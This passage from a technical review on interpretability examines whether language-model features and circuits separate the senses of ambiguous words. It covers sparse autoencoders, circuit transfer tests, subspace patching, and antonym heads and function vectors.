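Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form, but a feature that responds to 232 different words can't identify any one of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, offer a more plausible explanation for features this active. They studied features that respond to more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. Some tracked position in the text, some tracked the current topic, and others tracked whether a token was a content word such as a noun or verb.

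Their analysis did not include feature 5132, and they could explain fewer than half of the very active features they studied. Still, every target word in Ait Hou and Hwa's study was a noun or a verb, so a feature that responds to content words in general would appear not to distinguish between the senses of hundreds of them, even if it didn't track any particular word.

Features that track a single word also seem rare outside the first layer. Using a fairly strict definition, Cho and colleagues found 364 of them in GPT-2, 91% in the first layer. That leaves about 30 in the other 11 layers, each of which has 24,576 features. Cho and colleagues used different SAEs from Ait Hou and Hwa, so the counts are not directly comparable, but many of the sense-blind features in later layers probably respond to something broader than one word.

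### Better reconstruction does not guarantee separate senses

Developers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs a model's activations and how few features it uses. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAEs that do well on these measures also separate word senses. They took 1,112 sentence pairs from WiC, half of which use the shared word with the same meaning, and checked whether the same feature was most active at that word in both sentences.

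Ideally, the top feature would stay the same only when the meaning did. The results for three publicly available SAEs were:

| Model | Same top feature when the meaning is the same | Same top feature when the meaning differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

For Pythia and Gemma, the top feature was almost as likely to stay the same when the meaning changed as when it didn't.

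Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small and measured how accurately they distinguished same-meaning pairs from different-meaning pairs. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The SAEs' accuracy rose from 0.60 with 8 times as many features as the model has dimensions to 0.67 with 64 times as many, and was 0.66 with 128 times as many.

They then compared ways of deciding which features are active. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps all positive values. TopK keeps only the k largest, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Researchers introduced both alternatives to reconstruct activations better with fewer active features. In layer 4, ReLU nevertheless had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.76, compared with 0.66 to 0.67 for a version of JumpReLU and 0.62 to 0.66 for TopK.

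F1 is a poor guide here because an SAE can raise its score by rarely changing its top feature. An SAE whose top feature never changed within a pair would score 0.67, which is about what JumpReLU scored. For TopK with k = 384, the published precision and recall imply that the top feature changed in about 73% of the pairs with different meanings but also, wrongly, in 38% of those with the same meaning. This gives an accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for ReLU, depending on which of ReLU's published figures are used.

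The study gives good evidence that better reconstruction and sparsity need not improve the separation of senses. The results across layers also support this, since reconstruction got worse from about the sixth layer, but words with different meanings were more likely to have different top features. The study doesn't, however, establish that ReLU separates senses better than TopK.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. An SAE could fail the test even if its less active features separate the senses. Examining every feature in a circuit is safer than examining only the most active one.

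Training can also encourage SAEs to separate senses. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) penalised features that a second, smaller SAE could easily rebuild from shared parts. In GPT-2 large, a standard SAE had one feature for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", while the new method produced a separate feature for each use. In Gemma 2 9B, a standard SAE also mixed the food and web senses of "cookies".

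A score for how well the features matched their written descriptions rose only slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, while reconstruction error grew by 9.3%. Separating the senses did not always make features easier to describe. For example, the original feature for "too" scored 0.73, and the two new ones scored 0.68 and 0.17.

### How much superposition remains

Ait Hou and Hwa illustrate their argument with a diagram in which most of the neurons shared by two senses of "bank" track the word, and only "a small remainder" reflects true superposition. Their results don't support such a strong claim about neurons in general.

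One paper proposes a correction that lowers a neuron's polysemanticity score if the neuron tracks a word. In GPT-2, it reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. The paper describes the correction as conservative because it adjusts only the 50 neurons that best track each word, but doesn't show how many more neurons a fuller correction would reclassify.

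They also report that about 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word. They calculated this figure only for inputs with ambiguous words, in a dataset designed to include many pairs that share one, so, as they point out, it doesn't estimate how much superposition is spurious overall.

Another experiment suggests that word form occupies a small part of a model's activation space. For 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activations for a word's synonyms from the average for the word itself, then found the main directions in which these differences varied. Removing 20 of those directions, less than 1% of the total, cut the gap between same-word and same-meaning similarity from 0.119 to 0.047 in GPT-2 (about 60%) and from 0.097 to 0.033 in Pythia-1B (about 66%). The 37% to 51% fall they report for the gap is actually the fall in R.

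Some of the effect is built in, because the directions were chosen to separate words from their synonyms. The paper also contradicts itself about the change. It reports that in GPT-2, same-word similarity rose by 0.019 and same-meaning similarity fell by 0.054, which would have widened the gap to 0.192 instead of closing it. The sizes fit if the signs are reversed, so this is probably a reporting error.

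Word form and superposition are compatible explanations, since a model can store words themselves in superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the vectors that four families of open models use to score each possible next token. These models have tens of thousands of tokens but far fewer dimensions, so the vectors must overlap. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, about as expected if the model spread the vectors as evenly as possible. For GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, this implies a typical overlap of about 0.04.

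That study measured output vectors, not MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how many of Ait Hou and Hwa's flagged neurons store several concepts. *Signal in the Noise*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that semantically unrelated SAE features interfere with each other in small models, and that the patterns of interference carry over to larger models.

A neuron's response to two senses of "bank" is not by itself evidence of superposition. But this doesn't mean that most superposition disappears once researchers account for shared words.

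### Labelling the units in a circuit

Before describing what a unit in a circuit does, a researcher should measure its sense selectivity. The index compares only the two senses of a word, however, so it gives a low score both to a unit that tracks "light" and to one that responds to every adjective. Adding a synonym and an unrelated adjective separates the two cases:

| The unit tracks | "light" (colour) | "light" (weight) | "pale" | "new" |
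|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "light" | high | high | low | low |
| Pale colour | high | low | high | low |
| Low weight | low | high | low | low |
| Adjectives in general | high | high | high | high |

Each sense of "light" needs several nouns, because a unit that responds more strongly to "The suitcase is light" than to "The wall is light" may be responding to luggage. The prompts with "new" should use the same nouns. If the unit still separates suitcases from walls in those prompts, it is tracking the noun.

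The researcher should measure each unit at the position where it acts in the circuit. A unit at the final token may respond to "heavy" as a likely answer, even if it doesn't respond to the sense of "light".

Researchers who have too many units to label should start with the most active ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of SAEs and measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input. The ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The features with the largest shares were generally harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, so Zhang and Wang recommend checking for this before using an SAE to trace circuits.

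Separating word-tracking units from meaning-tracking units can change how similar two circuits look. Suppose the circuits that produce "heavy" and "dark" as opposites of "light" have 50 units each and share 40, of which 36 track the word "light". The shared units are two thirds of the 60 units in the two circuits combined. Without the word-tracking units, the circuits share only 4 of 24 units, or one sixth. Both figures are worth reporting because the word-tracking units may be necessary for producing either opposite.

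A unit's label describes when the unit is active, not what it causes. A sense-selective unit may be active when "light" refers to weight, yet have no effect on the answer. Patching the unit and recording the logits of "heavy" and "dark" separately shows whether it helps determine which of the two the model predicts.

The main drawback of this method is that it needs a lot of labelled data. With ten prompts per sense, a unit with no preference will often appear to have one. With 50 per sense, its score will exceed 0.5 only about 1% of the time. One word with two senses therefore needs about 100 prompts, and the controls with "pale" and "new" add another 150.

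Templates make sense labelling manageable for a single word, since the researcher chooses the sense when choosing the noun, though people should still check that each prompt reads as intended. Labelling a large vocabulary is much harder. At 100 prompts per word, Ait Hou and Hwa's 407 words would need 40,700 prompts, more than the number of sentences in SemCor. They also tried to find the word-form directions without sense labels, using words with similar input vectors in place of synonyms. The resulting directions overlapped with those found using labels by only 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.026 by chance, so researchers still need the labels.

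## Testing whether two different circuits are two mechanisms

Suppose a researcher has found two circuits, one that gives "heavy" as the opposite of "light" after "suitcase" and one that gives "dark" after "room". Each has 100 edges, and they share 40. The model may still use one mechanism for both senses, in which case counting the circuits as two mechanisms would be a false split.

A transfer test is more informative. The researcher runs the "heavy" circuit on the "room" prompts and checks whether it outputs "dark". If it does, the 60 edges found only in the "dark" circuit are not essential for that output, and the two circuits may be versions of one mechanism.

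### Why different edges prove little

Models often have more than one route to the same result. Suppose either of two heads can carry the sense of "light" to the final token. A search that removes edges one at a time will drop the head with the slightly smaller effect, and the other head then becomes essential. The search might keep one head for the "suitcase" prompts and the other for the "room" prompts, even though the model uses both heads for both.

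The results also depend on the settings of the search. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds that on the task with John and Mary, one of GPT-2's induction heads, which respond to repeated text, ranks second in importance with the original corrupted prompt. When the same model is tested with another common type of corrupted prompt, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26.

Which of two circuits is larger can depend on how faithful they are required to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. Small circuits reproduced more of the behaviour in the ordinary model than in the other. The two models needed circuits of the same size at 85% faithfulness, and above that the ordinary model needed the larger one. The researcher should therefore choose a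 faithfulness level in advance and require both circuits for "light" to reach it.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether structurally different circuits for one task also work differently. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the sixth word. The words were unrelated in meaning, so the model could only answer by copying.

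The researchers varied how common the words were. They built four sets of prompts, each using words from a single frequency band. The bands were based on word frequency in the models' training data and matched for word length. A fifth set, the control, used words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. For each set, the researchers searched for a circuit three times, with fresh words each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits in total.

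The search algorithm, ACDC, removes an edge if replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the model's output. The corrupted prompt had random words in place of the five repeated words.

The circuits looked specialised, because two from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. Depending on the model, the average overlap was 0.39 to 0.80 within a band and 0.37 to 0.76 between bands. The gap was only 0.01 to 0.03, but it was statistically reliable in every model. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all but the smallest model. A researcher who ran one search per band could easily have reported a special mechanism for rare words.

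The transfer tests, however, gave evidence against separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five sets and added the edges found for only one band. If the added edges did something specific to that band, they should have helped mainly with its words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Transfer efficiency, the gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the edges' own band, was therefore 0.97. It was 0.81 in the smallest model and between 0.93 and 0.96 in the other three. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

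Together, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five recovered only 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest, probably because the models have redundant routes and the search can find a different one each time. The 40 edges that the two circuits for "light" share could therefore understate how much of the mechanism is common to both senses.

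### How strong the evidence is

A second search method, based on attribution, supports the result. It selected quite different edges from ACDC's, with an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60, but its circuits also did little better on their own band, by 4.6 percentage points at most.

However, the added edges did help their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, and this difference was statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to using activations from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. But zeroing left the three largest models close to chance, with almost no accuracy to compare. With average activations, the advantage in those models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, but not statistically significant. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible.

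Another test copied the residual stream at the final token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time. But this figure comes from each model's best layer, which was the last layer in three of the five models and close to it in the others. Like the late patches at "bank", a patch that late would probably succeed even if the two bands used different mechanisms.

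The study also had limited power. It had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on a grammatical task, in which the models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a nearer noun had the opposite number. In the three bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99. Only one of the five models did significantly better on its own band, by 0.019. A core of edges found in at least three of the five sets again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. However, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated circuits from the same band, so there was less apparent specialisation to explain.

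Both experiments varied word frequency, not word sense. Copying a rare word requires the same rule as copying a common one, so a shared mechanism was always likely. Answering "heavy" and answering "dark" require different knowledge about "light", so at least some separate components are more likely. The study shows that different circuits can share a mechanism, but not that the circuits for two senses do.

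### Keeping edges or whole components

The result of a transfer test depends on what the researcher keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit and replaces all other activations with values from the corrupted prompt. A source-level test is more lenient because it keeps all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit.

Suppose a head in the "heavy" circuit sends information about "suitcase" to ten later components, but only one of those edges is in the circuit. An edge-level test keeps only that one, while a source-level test keeps all ten.

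For the edges common to all five sets in the copying task, source-level accuracy was higher than edge-level accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. In the largest model, these edges were right about 12% of the time at the edge level but seemed almost perfect at the source level. The gap would be smaller for a complete circuit, which already scores well at the edge level.

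Source-level tests could easily lead researchers to mistake two mechanisms for one. If the circuits for "heavy" and "dark" contain the same heads but connect them differently, the test restores the missing connections, so both circuits pass on both senses.

### A task with two known mechanisms

To check that their test could detect two mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a task that requires two. The first token of each prompt was a cue that selected one of two rules. Under the first rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token that followed it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table of token pairs memorised in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different correct answers.

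The researchers trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. They then checked independently that the rules used different components. In six of the seven, disabling the attention heads in the top three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

They ran the same search and transfer tests on those six models:

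| Comparison | Overlap of edges | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 0.79 | 0.999 |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.21 | −0.06 |

Transfer within the same rule is measured as accuracy on new prompts relative to accuracy on the original ones, and transfer between different rules is measured as transfer efficiency. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits of the same size would overlap by about 0.14 by chance, so even the overlap of 0.21 was mostly uninformative.

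This is the closest published analogue to an ambiguous word. The cue corresponds to "suitcase" or "room", and the query token to "light". It shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist.

However, the two rules were unusually easy to tell apart, because one depended on attention and the other on MLPs. A pretrained model probably computes "heavy" and "dark" in similar ways, perhaps with different neurons in the same MLPs. A search that treats each MLP as one unit would miss that difference.

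The corrupted prompts also kept the cue, so the search could not find components whose only role is to read it. The experiment compared the two routes to an answer but did not examine the part of the model that selects between them.

### One circuit that fails on some prompts

A circuit can perform well on average and still miss a mechanism that the model uses on some prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this is true of the best-known circuit for the task with John and Mary. The paper compared the circuit's output with the full model's on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.

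When the two prompts in a pair differed only in the names, the KL divergence averaged 0.59, but the worst case was more than 15 standard deviations above that. In the worst cases, the full model gave the right name, while the circuit confidently repeated the wrong one or took a name from the corrupted prompt.

Another test also let the place and the object differ. Six of its ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic contexts may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. But the other four involved a basketball. In all ten, the right answer was a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contained only men's names, so gender may be at least as important as romance.

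A circuit for "light" could have the same weakness. It might work for suitcases and boxes but fail for light rain, where the model may rely on a memorised phrase. An average over many nouns would hide the failure, so the researcher should also look at the worst prompts. A random sample of 59 prompts is enough for a rough check, because the worst of them has a 95% chance of being beyond the true 95th percentile.

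*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the same circuit with prompts that break its supposed rule. The circuit supposedly suppresses the name that appears more than once, so the new prompts repeat both "Mary" and "John". A researcher could run a similar test for "light" with the sentence "The suitcase in the room is light". A circuit that uses the subject should produce "heavy", and one that uses the nearest noun should produce "dark".

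### Circuits that cluster by prompt

Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt can reveal groups that a single circuit would merge. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did this for the task with John and Mary. Their method traces which earlier components cause a head to attend to a particular token and identifies the signal each component sends, without using a corrupted prompt.

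Circuits for the same task can cluster differently in different models. In GPT-2 small, they formed two clusters, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening pair. In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller clusters, which depended on the wording of the prompt.

One of GPT-2's name movers appeared in both clusters but received very different signals in each, which a comparison of heads alone would have missed. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attended to that mark. When the right name came first, it relied on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

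A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. About 63% of GPT-2's signals had a description that matched better than chance. The study didn't test transfer, so it doesn't show that the edges used for one name order would fail on the other.

In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. The components were largely the same across languages, but many signals were specific to one language.

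Edge-level transfer tests can't detect a difference in what an edge carries. If the same head passes on "low weight" in one prompt and "pale colour" in another, both signals travel along the same edge. Whether that counts as one mechanism or two depends on the claim. A study might reasonably report one route that carries two kinds of information, but not that the model processes both senses of "light" identically.

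Before combining prompts, a researcher could trace circuits for 50 suitcase-type and 50 room-type prompts and cluster the circuits. If the circuits group by sentence template rather than by sense, the apparent difference between the "heavy" and "dark" circuits may come from the wording.

### Splits hidden by pooling positions

Most automatic searches give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this can distort a circuit in two ways. An edge that helps at one token and hurts at another can score near zero, and an edge with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

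To measure the first problem, they ranked the edges in GPT-2 small with and without this cancellation. About 17% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 4% when they ranked the edges the same way on different samples of prompts. The second problem affected a similar share of the top edges.

Haklay and colleagues score each edge separately at each position, including edges that carry information between positions. The resulting circuits matched the full model's answers with far fewer edges. For prompts of different lengths, they divide the text into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and compare the same span across prompts.

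Pooling can also hide a split between senses. Suppose a head combines "suitcase" with the first "light" but combines "room" with the second. A pooled search would put the same edges in both circuits and keep them at every position, so each circuit would also succeed on prompts for the other sense. A position-aware circuit for "heavy" would keep the head only at the first "light" and fail on the "room" prompts.

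No published study appears to have compared word senses this way. Even if transfer failed, the model might be running one mechanism at two different positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled positions, which they acknowledge may have made transfer look stronger. In a separate check, they found that the bands differed slightly in where the shared edges mattered.

### Patches that activate an unused route

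Researchers sometimes test for a shared mechanism by patching a single direction within a component instead of the whole component. For example, they might look for a direction that represents the sense of "light", then change it and see whether the model's output changes from "heavy" to "dark". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can work through a route the model doesn't normally use.

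A network of three neurons that outputs the same number it receives illustrates the problem. The first neuron copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third copies the input and passes it to the output, so it alone produces the result.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in information from a run with the input 5. The patch uses a direction that points equally along the first and second neurons. The runs differ by 4 on the first neuron and by 0 on the second, and the patch spreads the difference evenly, adding 2 to each:

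| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 5 | Weight in the output | Input 1 after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as intended, although the third neuron has not changed. The runs differ in a neuron that has no effect on the output, while a normally inactive neuron causes the output to change.

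Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that represents whether the right name comes first or second. Patching the best direction in an MLP outside the known circuit reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

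A direction in the residual stream performed much better. Patching it reduced the preference by 141%, so the model usually switched to the wrong name. After a similar removal, patching it still reduced the preference by 128%. The paper recommends patching the residual stream because the information can't bypass the patch to reach later layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger is an author of both papers. They argue that the unused routes are facts about how the network represents information, and they show that the removal test can reject a genuine direction. In the three-neuron network, patching the third neuron alone correctly gives 5. When the part of that direction that has no effect on the output is removed, the patch gives only 1.8.

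Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 result. The MLP patch that reduced the preference by 47% reversed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for fitting and testing each direction on the same pair of facts.

The reply makes a good case against relying on the removal test. But it doesn't account for the difference between patching one direction and patching the whole MLP, and that difference is a good reason to doubt that the model normally uses that direction. The two groups also agree that patching the residual stream works much better in this task.

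For "light", an unused route in an MLP could look like a second mechanism, leading a researcher to count one mechanism as two. To guard against this, the researcher should patch the residual stream, test the direction on new nouns, and report how often the answer changes from "heavy" to "dark". *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes another safeguard, which is to choose subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible instead of those that have the largest effect when patched.

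### A transfer test for "light"

The test needs one set of suitcase-type prompts, one set of room-type prompts, and separate nouns for finding and testing the circuits. Both sets should use the same corrupted prompt, such as "The thing is new. The opposite of new is". If the corrupted prompt contained "room", information about the room could reach the answer through edges outside the circuit. The "heavy" circuit might then pass the test without itself carrying the cue.

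The search should use the same algorithm and settings for both senses and measure the change in the whole output, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library with several search algorithms, makes it easier to repeat the search with a second method.

In the transfer test, an answer counts as correct if the right opposite has a higher logit than both the other opposite and "old", the answer to the corrupted prompt. An empty circuit should score 0, because the model is then running the corrupted prompt. All scores should be edge-level.

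A shared mechanism might produce these invented scores:

| Circuit | "suitcase" prompts | "room" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Found for "heavy" | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Found for "dark" | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Separate mechanisms might produce these:

| Circuit | "suitcase" prompts | "room" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Found for "heavy" | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Found for "dark" | 0.15 | 0.89 |

Scores should be compared within a column, since one set of prompts may be harder than the other. In the first table, the "heavy" circuit scores 0.87 on the "room" prompts and the "dark" circuit scores 0.89, so the two do almost equally well on these prompts, even if most of their edges differ.

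As in the test proposed for "soft", repeated searches within one sense give a baseline for judging the remaining difference of 0.02. Suppose five searches for "dark", each with different nouns, produce circuits that score between 0.85 and 0.92 on the "room" prompts. The "heavy" circuit's 0.87 is within that range, so the difference is not evidence of a separate mechanism. Edge overlap should also be compared with the overlap between repeated searches. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three searches for the same band, yet the circuits performed almost identically.

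Three searches per sense are too few for a strong statistical test. A permutation test shuffles the labels "heavy" and "dark" among the circuits and counts how often the own-sense advantage is at least as large as with the real labels. With three circuits per sense, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05. With five per sense, there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.004.

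If transfer fails, the wrong answers help show why. A "heavy" circuit that answers "heavy" on the "room" prompts can produce an opposite but can't switch senses. One that answers "old" has not produced an opposite of "light" in either sense.

Transfer may also fail in only one direction. In the copying task, the largest model's circuits for rarer words were right 92% of the time on common words, but its circuits for common words were right only 72% of the time on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger. If only one of the circuits for "light" transfers, the researcher should repeat the test with circuits of equal size.

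The two senses may share part of a circuit even when transfer is poor in both directions. The model might recognise "light" and the request for an opposite in the same way, then use different components to find "heavy" and "dark". To test this, the researcher can start with the edges that recur in most searches for both senses and add those that recur only for "heavy".

Suppose the shared edges alone score 0.50 on both sets of prompts. If the added edges raise the score to 0.90 for "suitcase" and 0.86 for "room", transfer efficiency is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9, and the added edges are useful for both senses. If they raise the "room" score only to 0.52, transfer efficiency is 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. The model then has a shared core with a separate branch for "heavy", so describing it as either one mechanism or two would be incomplete.

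## Checking published accounts of how models produce opposites

In nearly all published accounts of how language models produce opposites, researchers scored the model against a list with one right answer per word, so ambiguous words could have affected the results. Three accounts are worth checking in detail because they cover different parts of a model: attention heads, learned features and individual neurons.

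### Antonym heads

Some of an attention head's weights determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and the rest determine what it adds to the residual stream when it attends to a given token. The 2024 blog post on antonym heads looked mainly at the second set. It passed the vectors for 108 words (54 pairs) through each head's output weights and converted the results into logits. A head scored a point each time a word's listed opposite had the highest logit among the 108 words.

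The 13 models had between 70 million and 3 billion parameters. The author judged from plots of the scores that 11 of the models had antonym heads. In the other two, the smallest Pythia models, the best heads promoted any word from the same category, including synonyms.

One-partner scoring accepts only the listed contrast partner, so its scores are too low. For example, the best head in Pythia-1B lost a point for mapping "loud" to "soft".

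Suppose this head got 65 of the 108 words right, or 60%. If a reviewer accepted 10 of the 43 misses as valid partners, the score would rise to 75, or 69%. Almost a quarter of the apparent errors would then be valid answers that the answer key omitted.

The reviewer should list the valid partners before looking at the head's answers. Otherwise, the reviewer could easily accept loosely related words, which would raise the scores of heads that only promote words from the same category. The reviewer should also rescore every head with the new key, because it could change which one ranks first. A head with 60 listed opposites and 17 other valid ones would score 77 and overtake the head with 75.

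The restriction to 108 words can also hide ambiguity. If the list paired "light" with "dark" and left out "heavy", a head that strongly favoured "heavy" would still score a point as long as "dark" ranked above the other listed words. The author tried to keep the pairs independent, which makes visible clashes such as "loud" and "soft" rarer but also makes a word's second partner less likely to be on the list.

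The analysis of weights used no prompts, so each word had a single vector regardless of its sense. It shows which opposite a head promotes by default, but not whether the same head would promote "heavy" when "light" describes a suitcase and "dark" when it describes a room.

One head in Pythia-2.8B raises the logits of a word's opposites and lowers the logit of the word itself. Lowering the word's own logit, as the invented head C did with "soft", would not help the model choose between "hard" and "loud".

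### Where the ablations disagreed

The author also ran an ablation test on the four models with the highest-scoring heads. Each model's input was a list of pairs such as "true false" and "hot cold", one per line. The author replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured how much worse the model predicted the second word of each pair. The highest-scoring head had the largest effect in two of the four models.

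Output weights alone can't reliably predict this effect. According to the paper, a high-scoring head may rarely attend to the words in question, and a low-scoring one may act through later components.

Ambiguous words could also contribute to the mismatch, because the ablation test counts only one partner as correct too. Suppose that after "loud", a model gives "quiet" and "soft" a probability of 45% each, and that one head adds 2 to the logit of "soft" alone. Removing this head would raise the probability of "quiet" to about 74%. If "quiet" is the accepted answer, the test would count the head as harmful even though it promotes a valid opposite.

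This probably affects too few of the 54 pairs to explain the whole disagreement. The finding that antonym heads exist doesn't depend on it, since scoring against one partner mostly makes these heads look worse than they are. Comparisons between models are less certain. In both the Pythia and GPT-2 families, the best head in the largest model scored lower than the best head in the next largest, which the author attributes to the task being spread across several heads. But heads in the largest models might also produce unlisted partners more often, and rescoring would show whether they do.

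### One answer per word in later studies

Later research on antonyms has often used function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. To build one, they ran a model on prompts with solved examples of a task, such as giving opposites. They averaged the output of each of the few most important attention heads across these prompts, then summed the averages. Adding this vector at the final token of a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. In GPT-J, a vector from 10 of the model's 448 heads raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

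Todd and colleagues used source data that listed several opposites for some words, including both "difficult" and "complex" for "simple". In such cases, they used GPT-4 to select an answer and then checked the selection by hand. The final list has 2,398 pairs of single-token words. *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) reused the list, so any effect of those selections carried over.

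The choice of expected answer affects the vector as well as the score, because Todd and colleagues averaged only over prompts where the model ranked that answer first. If the expected opposite of "simple" is "difficult" but the model prefers "complex", that prompt contributes nothing to the vector. They applied a similar filter to their test words and found that removing it barely changed the average results. However, most words on their list may have only one common opposite, so this is weak evidence about the ambiguous ones.

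Recent studies still score models against one expected answer per word. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 95 antonym pairs and looked for the listed answer anywhere in the next five tokens. A model can pass by giving two opposites if one is the listed answer, but it fails if it gives only the unlisted one. A comparison in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) counts a prediction as right if it starts with the first three letters of the expected answer. If the expected opposite of "soft" were "hard", this rule would accept "harp" and reject "loud", even though "loud" is also an opposite of "soft".

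*Causality ≠ Invariance* provides rare measurements for several opposites of one word. Its prompts mixed antonym examples with French translations, and Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate the final word, "salty". Adding a function vector raised the probabilities of three opposites of "salty", as did adding a concept vector, which comes from heads whose outputs stay similar when the same relation appears in different prompt formats. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

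| Vector and the prompts it came from | sweet | fresh | bland | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, open-ended English | 56 | 16 | 6 | 78 |
| Concept vector, open-ended English | 49 | 8 | 3 | 60 |
| Concept vector, multiple choice | 35 | 12 | 4 | 51 |

The main measure counts only the expected answer, "sweet", so it misses 22 of the 78 points that the function vector adds. It also exaggerates how much the function vector's effect weakens when the format changes. Between the last two rows, the gain for "sweet" falls by 29%, while the gain for all three opposites falls by 15%. Part of the apparent loss is a shift from "sweet" to "fresh". These figures come from a single word, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

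### What a function vector can't choose

A function vector is the same for every word, so it can't by itself select "heavy" as the opposite of "light" for a suitcase and "dark" for a room. Todd and colleagues give a related argument that it can't work by adding a fixed offset to each word's vector. If w and w′ are the vectors for "big" and "small", the offset v would have to satisfy both w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w. Adding the two equations gives v = 0, so the offset would leave every word unchanged. An ambiguous word creates a second contradiction, since the same offset would have to take "light" to both "heavy" and "dark".

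The function vector more likely triggers a computation in later layers. Todd and colleagues found that adding it near the end of the network, where few layers remain to carry out that computation, had almost no effect. Nadaf converted function vectors directly into vocabulary scores, and even vectors that produced over 90% accuracy gave incoherent lists of words. If the vector carries only the instruction to give an opposite, the choice of partner must come from the word, its cue and the layers that process them.

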